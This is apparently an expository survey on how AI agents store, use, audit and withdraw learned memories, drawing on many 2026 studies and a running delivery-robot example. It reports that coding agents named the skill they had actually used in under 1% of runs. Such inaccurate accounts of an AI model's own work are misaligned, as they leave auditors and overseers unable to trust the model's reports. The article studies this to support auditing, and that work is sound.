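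The agent using Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, did worse with its knowledge store than without it, even though the store had the same careful structure. Haiku may have written poor entries or been unable to use good ones. Giving it the entries that Opus wrote would help separate these explanations.

With Opus, lessons from failures seem to account for most of KEEL's improvement. KEEL passed 63.9% of the tasks with lessons alone and 59.0% with skills alone. Adding skills to lessons gained only three more tasks, although Fan and colleagues call the two complementary. KEEL also raised the average cost of a task with Opus from $0.19 to $0.80, or from about $0.43 to $1.22 for each task passed.

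Deterministic code can check that a claim cites a passed test, but the Analyzer has to judge whether the cited action made the test pass. Fan and colleagues name this dependence on the Analyzer as KEEL's limitation. The method also needs a verifier that reports on each requirement separately. Software and spreadsheet tasks often allow this, but a delivery robot may learn only that the parcel arrived late.

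### Layers of memory and "dreaming"

An agent that writes a note during a task has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines this problem in Claude models. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean account of the study, describes the study's four layers of memory. Transcripts hold the original record of each session. Notes hold what the agent thought worth keeping, and a wiki or similar structure connects material by topic. The top layer is a short text that the harness loads into every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.

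Between sessions, the agent can reorganise these layers through what Anthropic calls *dreaming*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and curates the memories. The process is ordinary computation by a language model, and it produces text that people can read.

Part of the study compared how two models took notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders after about 10,000 steps, with separate files for battles, items and characters. It had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. The newer Claude Fable 5 had ten files, one general file at the top level and nine in two folders, and had won four badges. It left out whatever the screen already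 showed, such as money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out.

Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general, so the badges don't measure the quality of its notes. But the older model's notes clearly hindered it. Many went out of date as the game progressed, and the model once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move.

A test with database questions isolates the effect of memory better, because it compares each model with itself. The agent answered a series of questions, received the correct answer after each one and could write notes for later. Memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838, 박정환 reports. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when Anthropic told them to record only failures, 机器之心 reports. This seems to conflict with KEEL's good results from failure lessons alone. One possible reason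 is that a correct answer about a database often contains facts that help with the next question, so leaving it out of the notes does more harm there.

Dreaming can also repair a note. In one Pokémon run, Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain. Using the building as a landmark, it fell back down the same one-way slope three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same notes. Claude compared them with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note, and with the corrected version it reached the city. This is a single case, but the repair depended on still having the transcripts to check the note against, and that condition applies more widely.

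The largest test used about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had acquired. These contained about 420 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Claude Opus 5 agents built a wiki from the documents over 128 sessions, and Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions against lists of criteria. The answers met 53% of the criteria with search alone, 48% with the wiki alone, and 61% with both. Using both also took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

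Twenty-five questions are too few to measure the size of that advantage precisely, and building the wiki also uses tokens. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, the agent would have to answer 6,400 questions with the wiki before it saved as many tokens as building it had used. How much the wiki helps also depends on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, answers with the wiki scored 87% and answers with search alone scored 73%. On another legal task, where a search could usually find the answer in a single file, the wiki gave no clear advantage.

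### How readable the notes are in practice

Reading an entire notes folder may not be practical, even if each sentence in it is readable. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) gives the size of the two Pokémon memories as about 978,000 and 43,400 characters. At 200 words a minute and six characters a word, a person would need more than 13 hours to read the older model's notes and 36 minutes to read the newer model's. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, at least for notes. A wiki can still be longer than its sources. Claude wrote a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes from ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes, so the documents themselves would have been quicker to read.

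Notes also keep changing. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 707 edits to text files by three agents over 22 days, or about 32 a day. A supervisor who spent two minutes on each edit would need just over an hour a day. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, people can read and edit each memory directly, and every change creates a permanent version. A reviewer can use these versions to see what changed and when, but must still judge whether each change was right.

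A guess looks much like a fact once an agent has written it down. In the database test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Later models tested more of their ideas and marked which ones they had confirmed. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes before answering and to test its guesses explicitly, its score nearly doubled.

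Stronger models still write down doubtful rules. After seven failed attempts to catch a very easy Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses, succeeded at once and recorded the change as a technique for next time. But if every throw had a one-in-three chance of success regardless of rhythm, the next throw could have worked by luck. A reader can see how weak the evidence is because the note describes how the rule came about. If a later merge shortened the note to "change rhythm after three failures", a reader could no longer see why the rule is doubtful.

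Repeated summarising causes this kind of loss by design. *Use and Disuse* (2026) instructs the model to retell older narratives "one grain coarser" each time it merges memories, dropping individual steps first. The robot's log might record that the pharmacy door jammed during a test of the emergency power. After one merge, the log might keep only that the pharmacy door jammed, and after another, only that the robot had trouble with doors in the clinic. By then nobody could tell that the jam happened only because of the power test. To limit the loss, the paper also has the model carry forward separate items of knowledge with every identifying detail. This works only if the model recognised the power test as important when it first extracted the lesson.

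Summaries can also omit facts without the reader noticing. In another of Anthropic's legal tests, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A briefing based on the resulting wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the marking list. The table was legible, but a reader would have needed the contracts to notice what was missing. Claude later revised its own instructions to give each contract its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word.

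*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) proposes avoiding much of this by summarising only when a question comes up. Kumar, who writes for the software company Hatchery, let agents search their own event logs with database queries and reports that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks. With strong models, adding dreaming gave no gain over searching the logs alone. Anthropic's results conflict with this for questions that draw on many documents, but not for questions that a single document can answer, so the better method probably depends on how widely the relevant facts are scattered. For an auditor, it matters more that Kumar's design keeps the event log permanently and treats every summary as a view of it. The auditor can then compare a wrong or incomplete summary with the original, provided that the operator can store and protect all the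 logs.

### Learned memories that nobody can read

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, contrasts *explicit* experience, such as written notes, with *implicit* experience, which developers train into the model's weights to save processing and space in the context. If the robot had learned about motorised doors implicitly, a technician would have to rely on behavioural tests and imperfect methods for examining weights.

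Many developers may end up using both. The survey describes hybrid systems that collect written lessons and periodically train them into the weights. Cai and colleagues propose something similar, in which the agent's frequently used rules become "second nature", and they list keeping such skills interpretable as an unsolved challenge.

The written lessons could still help an auditor of a hybrid agent, because they show what the training was supposed to teach. But the network may have learned something different from the same examples, as it can with recordings in an experience buffer, and the auditor could not tell this from the written lessons.

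## Whether agents act on what their memories say

The delivery robot waits at the pharmacy door, and its notes folder contains the line "Wait at motorised doors." A technician who reads the line will probably conclude that it explains the waiting. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- Readability: a person can understand what the store contains.
- Completeness: the store contains everything the agent has learned.
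- Causation: what the store says causes the agent's behaviour.

If all three premises are true, anyone who reads the store can explain how learning has changed the agent's behaviour. Written notes are fairly readable, except when there are too many of them. Researchers have tested the other two premises, mostly by changing what an agent remembers and watching what it does.

### Whether the notes contain everything

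If a developer freezes a model's weights, the store is complete by definition, as long as it includes every recording, program and setting the agent keeps. The written lessons, which people are most likely to read, may still be incomplete. If the developer also trains the weights, even the full set of files can leave out some of what the agent has learned.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares learning through notes with learning through weights on visual puzzles. The agent has to work out each puzzle's rule, and each request for an example or wrong answer uses up some of its budget. Over 200 rounds, 25 puzzles recur with new inputs. The paper then tests the agent on those puzzles and on 100 it has never seen.

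Some experiments used a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, to teach a weaker one, Qwen3.5-9B. Training the weaker model's weights to imitate the stronger one's replies cut its spending by 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on new ones. Putting all 71 of the stronger model's saved files into the weaker model's prompt cut spending by 64% on familiar puzzles but made no measurable difference on new ones. The stronger model also wrote a letter of advice for future puzzles, which didn't help with new ones either.

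The training taught, in part, how to operate the harness, which the weaker model had struggled with. But the trained model solved about 50 of the 100 new puzzles, while the untrained model solved only 31 even when it didn't have to use the harness. An agent that both writes notes and trains its weights could therefore have general skills that its notes don't convey.

### Tampering with memories

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' memories to test whether those memories affect what the agents do. The study covers four agent frameworks, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks, ranging from competition mathematics to household chores in a simulated home. The models' weights stay frozen throughout. The researchers consider a memory faithfully used if changing it changes what the agent does.

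They tampered with raw experience by emptying it but leaving its heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting attempts at unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed lessons, corrupted some of the words, or replaced the lessons with irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" or with meaningless symbols. For comparison, they also removed each kind of memory entirely, including its heading.

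G-Memory, a framework for teams of agents, stores both past attempts and lessons. Running on Qwen3-235B, it completed 78.4% of 134 household tasks. Replacing its reference collection of successful attempts with unrelated ones lowered the rate to 47.8% (41 fewer tasks), while replacing its lessons with meaningless symbols lowered it only to 77.6% (one fewer task). With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own past attempts cut success on the same tasks from 75.4% to 47.0%, while tampering with the lessons had small and inconsistent effects.

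The researchers also tested whether agents ignore lessons only because they have raw experience to use instead. They ran ReasoningBank, a framework that stores only lessons, on tasks from four kinds of website. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to the lessons' content. The agents seemed to benefit from having a block of advice in the prompt, regardless of its content.

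Using larger models didn't solve the problem. In tests of six Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones completed more tasks but still responded much more to changes in raw experience than to changes in lessons. The models wrote these lessons themselves, so the larger ones should also have had better lessons.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, which are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. In one, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order. Without lessons, the agent opened the order and correctly answered $365.42. With lessons, it cited advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and answered $2,126.32. They classify such failures as being distracted from the goal, relying on wrong assumptions, or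 jumping to a conclusion. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website.

They also suggest that models are biased towards what is happening in the current task. To test this, they estimated how sensitive a model's output was to each part of its prompt. Lessons had little influence in any layer, past attempts had a moderate influence, and the current attempt dominated the later layers. However, they measured this only right before the agent's final action, so they could have missed the influence of a lesson that shaped the plan at the start.

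Finally, some tasks don't require experience because the model already knows enough. On one set of questions that involve combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its memory intact and between 63% and 65% under each of the seven kinds of tampering. This explains why memory sometimes makes no difference, but it applies equally to raw experience and lessons, so it can't explain why agents respond to one more than the other.

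### What a flat success rate can hide

The study defines faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but most of its evidence is success rates, which can stay the same when behaviour changes. Suppose that tampering with the delivery robot's notes makes 12 out of 100 deliveries fail that would have succeeded, and 12 succeed that would have failed. The success rate is unchanged, although the notes affected at least 24 deliveries. Tampering might also make the robot take the lift instead of the corridor on every trip, and it could still deliver every parcel. The refund case shows that lessons can change what an agent does, at least if the agent's stated reasoning is accurate.

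Small effects would also be hard to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of 100 questions correctly with its lessons intact, and between 47% and 56% after tampering. If two such runs were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points. Using the same questions each time reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

A lesson can look unused because the model already behaves that way without it. One lesson in the study is to look up an exact name to avoid confusing people with similar names. A capable model would probably do this anyway, so deleting the lesson changes nothing. The lesson may describe the agent's behaviour correctly, but it doesn't explain it.

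The tampering may also have damaged raw experience more than it damaged lessons. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, error codes replace a few words, but the advice is still easy to follow. The example of an irrelevant past attempt is misleading as well as irrelevant. It shows an agent answering a question about the birthplace of a singer's father by looking up two mathematicians and concluding "yes". An agent that did badly after reading this may have been copying the bad example, so the drop in its score doesn't show that it had been relying on the original attempt.

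*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence that the content of a lesson can affect an agent's performance. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same purpose, one giving a correct procedure and the other a wrong one. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps and succeeded at 40% with the correct skills, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The difference between correct and wrong skills is only about six tasks, but the test is a good one because both versions look alike and cover the same material.

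In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept the guidance they wrote for each task with agents that discarded it after use. With Llama-4-Scout, household-task success was 26.7% for agents that kept the guidance and 54.7% for those that discarded it. Such a large loss is hard to explain if agents ignore condensed experience, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the guidance's content from the effect of having more text to read.

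These results suggest that agents can follow specific procedures but often don't need the content of general advice. An auditor can't tell from the wording of a lesson whether the agent is using what it says.

### Copying past attempts, errors included

The evidence that memories cause behaviour is stronger for raw experience, partly because agents imitate it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents: one answers questions about medical records, one plans a car's path and one detects attacks on networks. They found that the more closely a task resembled one in memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with that earlier task.

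That pattern alone doesn't prove copying, since a model may solve similar problems in similar ways without any memory. In a further test, the driving agent retrieved the same past cases, but with its own recorded paths replaced by correct ones. This improved performance immediately, so errors in the recorded paths had been causing errors in new ones. When the agent stored every attempt, good or bad, the performance gap between using its own paths and using correct ones widened over time.

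| What the agent stored | Medical records: correct answers | Driving: acceptable paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new after an initial set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Only attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

If the delivery robot retrieves Tuesday's recording and pushes the pharmacy door again, the recording may be a good but incomplete explanation of the push.

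Errors may also pass between recordings and lessons. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a wrong lesson leads to a bad attempt, and the agent later derives the same wrong lesson from the recording of that attempt. In most of the six settings they examined, a lesson was more likely to be associated with failure if an earlier lesson that contributed to it was too. This is a correlation, and the figures don't include group sizes, so it doesn't show how often the cycle occurs. If the cycle occurs, it would mislead an auditor who treated the recording as independent evidence for the lesson.

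### Rules that never reach the agent

A note can't affect a decision if the agent never sees it. In *Continual-ARC*, the puzzle-solving agent mentioned earlier received a relevant rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. On those 40, it used an average of 10.6% of its budget and solved every puzzle. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, almost as much as the 24.7% that an agent whose memory the researchers had wiped used on returning puzzles. The 40 occasions weren't a random sample, so some of the difference could be due to the puzzles themselves.

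Another framework in the same study, openclaw, wrote dozens of notes when the researchers asked it to store useful information. In the 329 logged cases where a puzzle later returned, it read a note named for that puzzle only once. A third framework, hermes-agent, loaded a skill nearly every time a puzzle returned, but the skills mostly contained general advice and didn't reduce the resources needed to solve the puzzles.

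An agent may read a correct, specific note and still not act on it. In one experiment, Lenton and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B access to programs that the stronger model had written and told it where to find them. In 22 games, before paying for any examples, it opened a program that would have produced the right answer, but it solved only 14 of those games at no cost. A stronger model would probably do better, but the result separates four things that an auditor might confuse: whether the note exists, whether the agent reads it, whether it is right and whether the agent acts on it.

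### Getting agents to use their notes

Clear instructions help. In the same experiment, the weaker model opened the relevant program in 30 of the last 50 games when its instructions specified where to look, and in 7 of the last 50 when they didn't.

In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, a follow-up to the tampering study, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to consult its memory. With Qwen3-32B and G-Memory, the agent completed 83.3% of household tasks. When the researchers blanked whatever it retrieved, the rate fell to 75.4%, so the memories were helping when the agent asked for them. However, GPT-5.2 hardly ever asked, and the method improves performance partly by letting strong models ignore their notes. The method also gives an auditor a record of each request. If the log shows that the robot consulted nothing before it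 pushed a door, the auditor can rule out the notes as the immediate cause.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a separate memory agent to decide when to issue a reminder. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the attempts it came from, so that an agent can open the original record and check whether the lesson applies. This seems promising for auditors too, because they could follow the same links.

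Wang and colleagues' agent stores no lessons. It keeps long recordings of past attempts, writes temporary guidance from them when a task seems to need it, and then discards the guidance. It succeeded at 59.9% of tasks on average across nine combinations of model and environment, compared with 53.5% for agents that used past attempts directly and 49.0% for agents that stored lessons. Unless an operator saves the temporary guidance, however, an auditor has only the recordings to read.

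### Testing a note by intervention

The evidence that memories affect what an agent does is strongest for past attempts and specific programs, and weakest for short, general lessons. A busy technician would read the lessons first because they are the easiest to read, but they may be the least useful for explaining the agent's actions.

Asking the agent which notes it used is not a reliable way to find out. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) examined coding agents that had two similar skills installed. When one skill ran in place of the other, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of runs.

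An auditor can instead change the note and observe the next action. Suppose the auditor puts a simulated robot in front of a motorised door 20 times with each of four versions of the note. These invented results show three patterns that would mean different things:

| Version of the note | Waits if the note causes the waiting | Waits if the model already knew the lesson but follows notes | Waits if the model ignores the note |
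|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait at motorised doors" | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| No note | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Unrelated note of the same length | 5 | 19 | 18 |
| "Push motorised doors" | 2 | 3 | 19 |

Reversing the note can distinguish a robot that already knew the lesson from one that ignores its notes, which removing the note can't do. This matters to the clinic because a technician could correct the first robot by editing its notes but would waste time editing the second's. The unrelated note shows whether any block of text would have had the same effect. *AhaBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, uses similar controls, comparing each extracted rule with irrelevant and shuffled text of the same length.

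A robot might also reject the reversed note because it seems dangerous, and the auditor could mistake this for ignoring the note. The auditor could avoid this by testing a harmless detail, such as whether to wait on the left or the right of the door. If the robot also has recordings of itself waiting, the auditor should remove the note and the recordings separately and then together, because either alone might be enough to produce the behaviour.

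*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes an audit that swapped the memories of a robot whose task was to put an object back. The robot's actions changed in all 64 pairs of tests, but it made the choice that matched its memory only 73% of the time. A change in action is therefore not enough to show that an agent follows its memory, and an auditor should state in advance which action each version of a memory ought to produce.

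These tests show what happens when the robot sees a note, so the auditor also needs to know how often it sees the note in ordinary work. Retrieval logs can show that, but they are unreliable evidence of a note's effect. If the harness tends to retrieve a note on easy trips, the note will appear to make trips succeed. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) addresses this by reserving some of the agent's context for memories that the usual ranking doesn't select, which makes it possible to estimate their effects.

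Testing 500 notes, with four versions of each and 20 trials per version, would take 40,000 trials, even if each note applied to only one situation. It therefore makes sense to start with notes about dangerous actions and notes that someone plans to cite as an explanation. The auditor should run the tests on a copy of the robot and delete the recordings afterwards. Otherwise the robot might later retrieve a recording in which it obeyed "Push motorised doors" and copy what it did.

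## Tracing, correcting and withdrawing what an agent has learned

Suppose a technician finds that one of the delivery robot's notes controls its behaviour and is wrong. Rewriting the note takes a minute, but it takes much longer to find out why the robot wrote it, what else the robot concluded from it, and whether an older note should be restored. These questions concern the note's provenance.

For an update to be explainable and reversible, the store has to record the update's source, its time, the evidence for it, what it replaced and what the agent later derived from it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) gives a similar list and adds the project or equipment that a memory applies to. It also warns that attaching a citation to an interpretation doesn't make it primary evidence.

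### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. It attaches one or more *justifications* to each belief. A justification lists beliefs that the system must hold and beliefs that it must not hold. For the robot, the justification for "wait at the pharmacy door" could require "the door is motorised" and exclude "the power is off". The system labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and "out" otherwise.

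When the robot learns that the power is off, the system withdraws the belief "wait at the pharmacy door" and rechecks every belief that depends on it. The system keeps the withdrawn belief in storage and restores it when the power returns, without any new learning. If a nurse has also asked the robot to wait at that door, the belief has a second justification and remains active throughout the power cut.

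Doyle ruled out circular support. "Corridor B is busy" can't rest on "avoid corridor B" if the robot's only reason to avoid the corridor is that it is busy. When beliefs contradict each other, Doyle's system traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and withdraws one of them. It doesn't check whether a justification is good, so a rule based on a broken sensor stays in place until somebody withdraws the claim that the sensor works.

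### Rational belief change

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked what conditions any rational change of belief should meet, whatever program carries it out. Their account, known as AGM, treats an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from them. The agent can expand K by adding a belief, contract it by giving one up, or revise it by accepting a belief A that may conflict with the others. Revision combines the first two operations:

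K * A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

The agent first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply A is false, then adds A. AGM sets conditions, called postulates, for each operation. After a revision, for example, the agent must believe A, and if A did not conflict with its old beliefs, it must keep them all.

Logic often doesn't settle which belief an agent should give up. Suppose the robot believes that corridor B is slow, and that if B is slow, the morning delivery has to use corridor A. If it then learns that the delivery doesn't have to use A, it must give up one of those two beliefs. In AGM, the choice depends on a ranking of which beliefs the agent is least willing to lose.

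AGM also doesn't record the reasons for beliefs. If the robot gives up "corridor B is slow", the postulates allow it to keep believing that the delivery has to use A, because K contains that conclusion as a belief like any other. Doyle's system would withdraw the conclusion unless another justification supported it.

One postulate, *recovery*, is controversial. If an agent gives up a belief and later adds it back, recovery requires the agent to regain every belief it lost in giving it up. Suppose the robot has read on a plan that the library has a loading bay with a ramp. It learns that the plan was unreliable, so it stops believing that there is a loading bay or a ramp. If it later sees a loading bay, recovery requires it to believe there is a ramp again, although it hasn't seen one.

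According to the survey *Always-On Agents*, one recent graph-based memory provably satisfies the AGM postulates when it updates and withdraws beliefs. This is a useful guarantee that beliefs change in an orderly way, but the agent can still hold false beliefs.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), built at Carnegie Mellon University, spent years storing beliefs in readable form and recording their sources. It began reading web pages in January 2010 to fill in categories such as "city" and relations such as which team an athlete plays for. Several components proposed facts, using evidence such as the phrase "mayor of" or lists on web pages. NELL accepted a proposal if one component was more than 90% confident, or if several agreed with less confidence.

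Carlson and colleagues reported in 2010 that NELL had acquired 242,453 beliefs in 67 days and that about 74% were correct. Accuracy fell during the run, from about 90% for beliefs acquired in the first third to 71% in the middle third and 57% in the last. By 2018 NELL's developers reported 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence score.

Steve Lohr described one cause of this drift in *The New York Times* in 2010. NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. Because it had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", it inferred from "I deleted my files" that files were probably baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, corrected the first mistake and restarted NELL's learning about that category. The early version of NELL never withdrew a belief it had accepted, so although its records could help a developer trace an error, it kept the beliefs that followed from that error.

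Recorded sources are also useful when nobody knows which beliefs are wrong. Nakos and Forbus, in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture*, describe a symbolic learner that extracted 976 facts from 2,679 encyclopedia articles. Its precision was 71.4%, so roughly 280 of the facts were wrong. If the system records each fact's source, it can give less weight to everything it learned this way, or a developer can withdraw the whole batch.

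### The slow corridor

Suppose the delivery robot has the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Corridor B is slow, at 5.25 minutes" |
| Source | The robot's own trip times |
| Time | 14 March |
| Evidence | 12 trips, each with the sensor that timed it |
| Replaced | "Corridor B takes 3 minutes", based on 8 trips in January |
| Built on it | "Leave for the ward at 8:25 by corridor A" |

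The robot needs evidence from at least five trips for any rule about a corridor. Corridor A takes 5 minutes and the medicine is due at the ward at 8:30, so the robot scheduled an 8:25 departure through A.

On 14 April a technician discovers that a sensor fitted in March registers every arrival three minutes late. That sensor recorded 6 minutes for each of nine trips, and a different sensor recorded 3 minutes for each of the other three, giving an average of (9 × 6 + 3 × 3) ÷ 12 = 5.25 minutes. Removing the nine bad readings leaves only three trips, which are too few to support the rule, so it is withdrawn.

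Three trips are also too few to establish that corridor B is fast. But the entry that the slow-corridor rule replaced is based on eight trips from before the sensor was fitted, so the robot can restore that entry and add the three good trips to its evidence. The robot also recalculates the schedule, which depended on the slow-corridor rule, and now leaves at 8:27 through B. If the pharmacist had asked for an 8:25 departure for some other reason, the robot would keep that time and change only the route.

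The records show why the agent's behavior changed. It had learned the rule from nine faulty readings, and the rule was removed when those readings were withdrawn. As a result, the morning delivery now leaves two minutes later and takes another corridor.

This repair works only if the robot recorded the dependencies. If the trips weren't labeled with the sensor's name, the technician would have to discard all twelve or none. If the rule weren't linked to the schedule, deleting the rule would leave the schedule in place, and the robot would go on avoiding corridor B. Searching the notes for "corridor B" wouldn't find the schedule, because it mentions only corridor A.

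The robot may also have learned the lesson in its network's weights. If it trains its route-planning network every night, it has done so 31 times since 14 March. Deleting the rule doesn't change the network, which may go on preferring A. The technician could restore the weights from 13 March, but the robot would lose a month of unrelated learning. Retraining from that date without the nine readings would keep more of that learning, though most of the month's recordings would still come from a robot that avoided corridor B. Subtracting the nine readings' influence from the current weights is unreliable, because estimates of how single recordings affect weights are too rough.

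### How much history a repair needs

Recording every dependency takes effort, and a conclusion can remain right after one of its sources turns out to be wrong. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a store has to record. In 50 simulated episodes, an assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions from these facts and saved its answers for later use. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

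When the assistant kept an outdated conclusion after such a correction, it answered 90.7% of the test questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Keeping outdated conclusions reduced accuracy more on a public benchmark with questions that require several facts in sequence. In 38 cases where an update had invalidated a stored intermediate answer, one model scored 92.1% if it had never stored such answers and 55.3% if it had kept the outdated one.

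Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. For example, if the assistant concluded "yes" from "A or B" when both were true, correcting A to false leaves the answer right because B is still true. A language model that recorded only the facts supporting each conclusion captured about half of the dependent conclusions in the longest chains, but repairs that followed its links reached 95–100% of the conclusions that needed repair. The same number of randomly chosen links, with the same overall accuracy, reached only about two thirds.

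Chae and colleagues explain this with the idea of a *certificate*, a set of facts that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other facts are. If nothing in the certificate changes, the conclusion stands. The robot's rule required at least five trips, so any five trips are a certificate. Only three of the twelve trips were sound, so whichever five the robot had recorded, at least two would have come from the faulty sensor. Discovering the fault would therefore have prompted the robot to check the rule again, but it would still have needed access to all twelve trips to do so correctly.

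A store could instead record a piece of evidence only if the conclusion would have failed without it, but this works badly. If the robot has twelve trips and needs at least five to support a conclusion, it could lose any one and still have enough, so it would record none of them. In the experiment, this approach found only 83–85% of the wrong conclusions.

Selective recording can use more tokens than it saves. When a language model chose the links, it used about 100,000 tokens per episode and saved roughly 2,500 tokens of repair work. A program that logged the links directly added 384 bytes. Half the history may be enough to repair an agent but not to audit it, since an auditor may want to know everything that a bad fact affected. The experiment also specified which facts were wrong, and finding them is often the hardest part in practice.

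### Memories that go out of date

A rule can also become wrong because the world has changed. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a memory system for this case. TEPA files each memory under a key, such as "corridor B, travel time", and counts the later observations that support it (s) and conflict with it (f). It then estimates the probability that the memory is still valid:

q = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

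TEPA withdraws a memory if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, a memory with ten supporting observations would remain after 24 conflicting ones. TEPA therefore also withdraws a memory if there are at least three recent observations and less than 34% of them support it.

Zhou and colleagues compared TEPA with an agent that had no memory and one that only ever added to its memory. These are the success rates after the correct answers had been fully reversed:

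| Test | No memory | Memory that only grows | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools in a simulation | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Choosing tools for real file operations | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| Following a user's preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

The agent whose memory only grew did worse than the one without memory because it kept retrieving answers that had been right before the reversal. In the tool tests, TEPA failed mostly in the first few tasks after the change, before it had enough conflicting evidence. The preference test used a variant that tries out new memories before adopting them. Over the whole test, including the periods before and after the reversal, this variant did no better than an agent without memory.

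Fixed programs chose the actions in all three tests, so the results isolate the effect of the memory rule but don't show how a language model would handle conflicting notes. In a separate test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. TEPA scored 89% on questions about a single fact, the same as overwriting the old value with the new one. It scored 4% on questions that required several facts in sequence.

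TEPA also depends on recognising that two memories concern the same thing. If two notes refer to the same corridor as "corridor B" and "the east corridor", TEPA will miss the conflict between them. *MoM* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a system that keeps current values alongside a record of their sources. The system worked well when the data came with consistent keys. On natural histories, it did worse than filtering memories at the time of reading, because extracting facts and naming them consistently was difficult.

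An agent can sometimes catch an outdated claim before anything contradicts it. *EA-Graph* (2026) ties each claim about a piece of software to the content used to verify it, and withdraws the claim when it goes out of date. The robot could similarly tie "the pharmacy door is motorised" to the door's maintenance record, and check the note whenever that record changed.

The store must also make a withdrawal visible to the agent. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) gave language models a summary of how many records in a store had each status and which topics they covered, then asked them to judge whether the store contained a usable answer to a question. With short topic lists, none of the five models reliably did better than a simple program that compared the wording of the question with the topics. The information recorded in the store limited all five models, so a stronger model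 may not compensate for a missing status.

### Hiding an entry and erasing it

TEPA moves withdrawn memories to an archive, where the agent doesn't normally retrieve them. Archiving a mistaken corridor rule is better than erasing it, because an auditor can still examine the rule and the robot can restore it. But archiving wouldn't satisfy a patient who asked the clinic to delete a recording of her.

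| Action | Can the robot still use the information? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the entry's search rank | Yes, if a query matches it well | The entry and all its copies |
| Withdraw the entry | Not by normal retrieval, but possibly through copies | The archived entry and its copies |
| Delete the entry | Possibly, through copies | Summaries, caches and traces in the weights |
| Delete the entry and its copies | Possibly, through the weights | Whatever the network learned from it |

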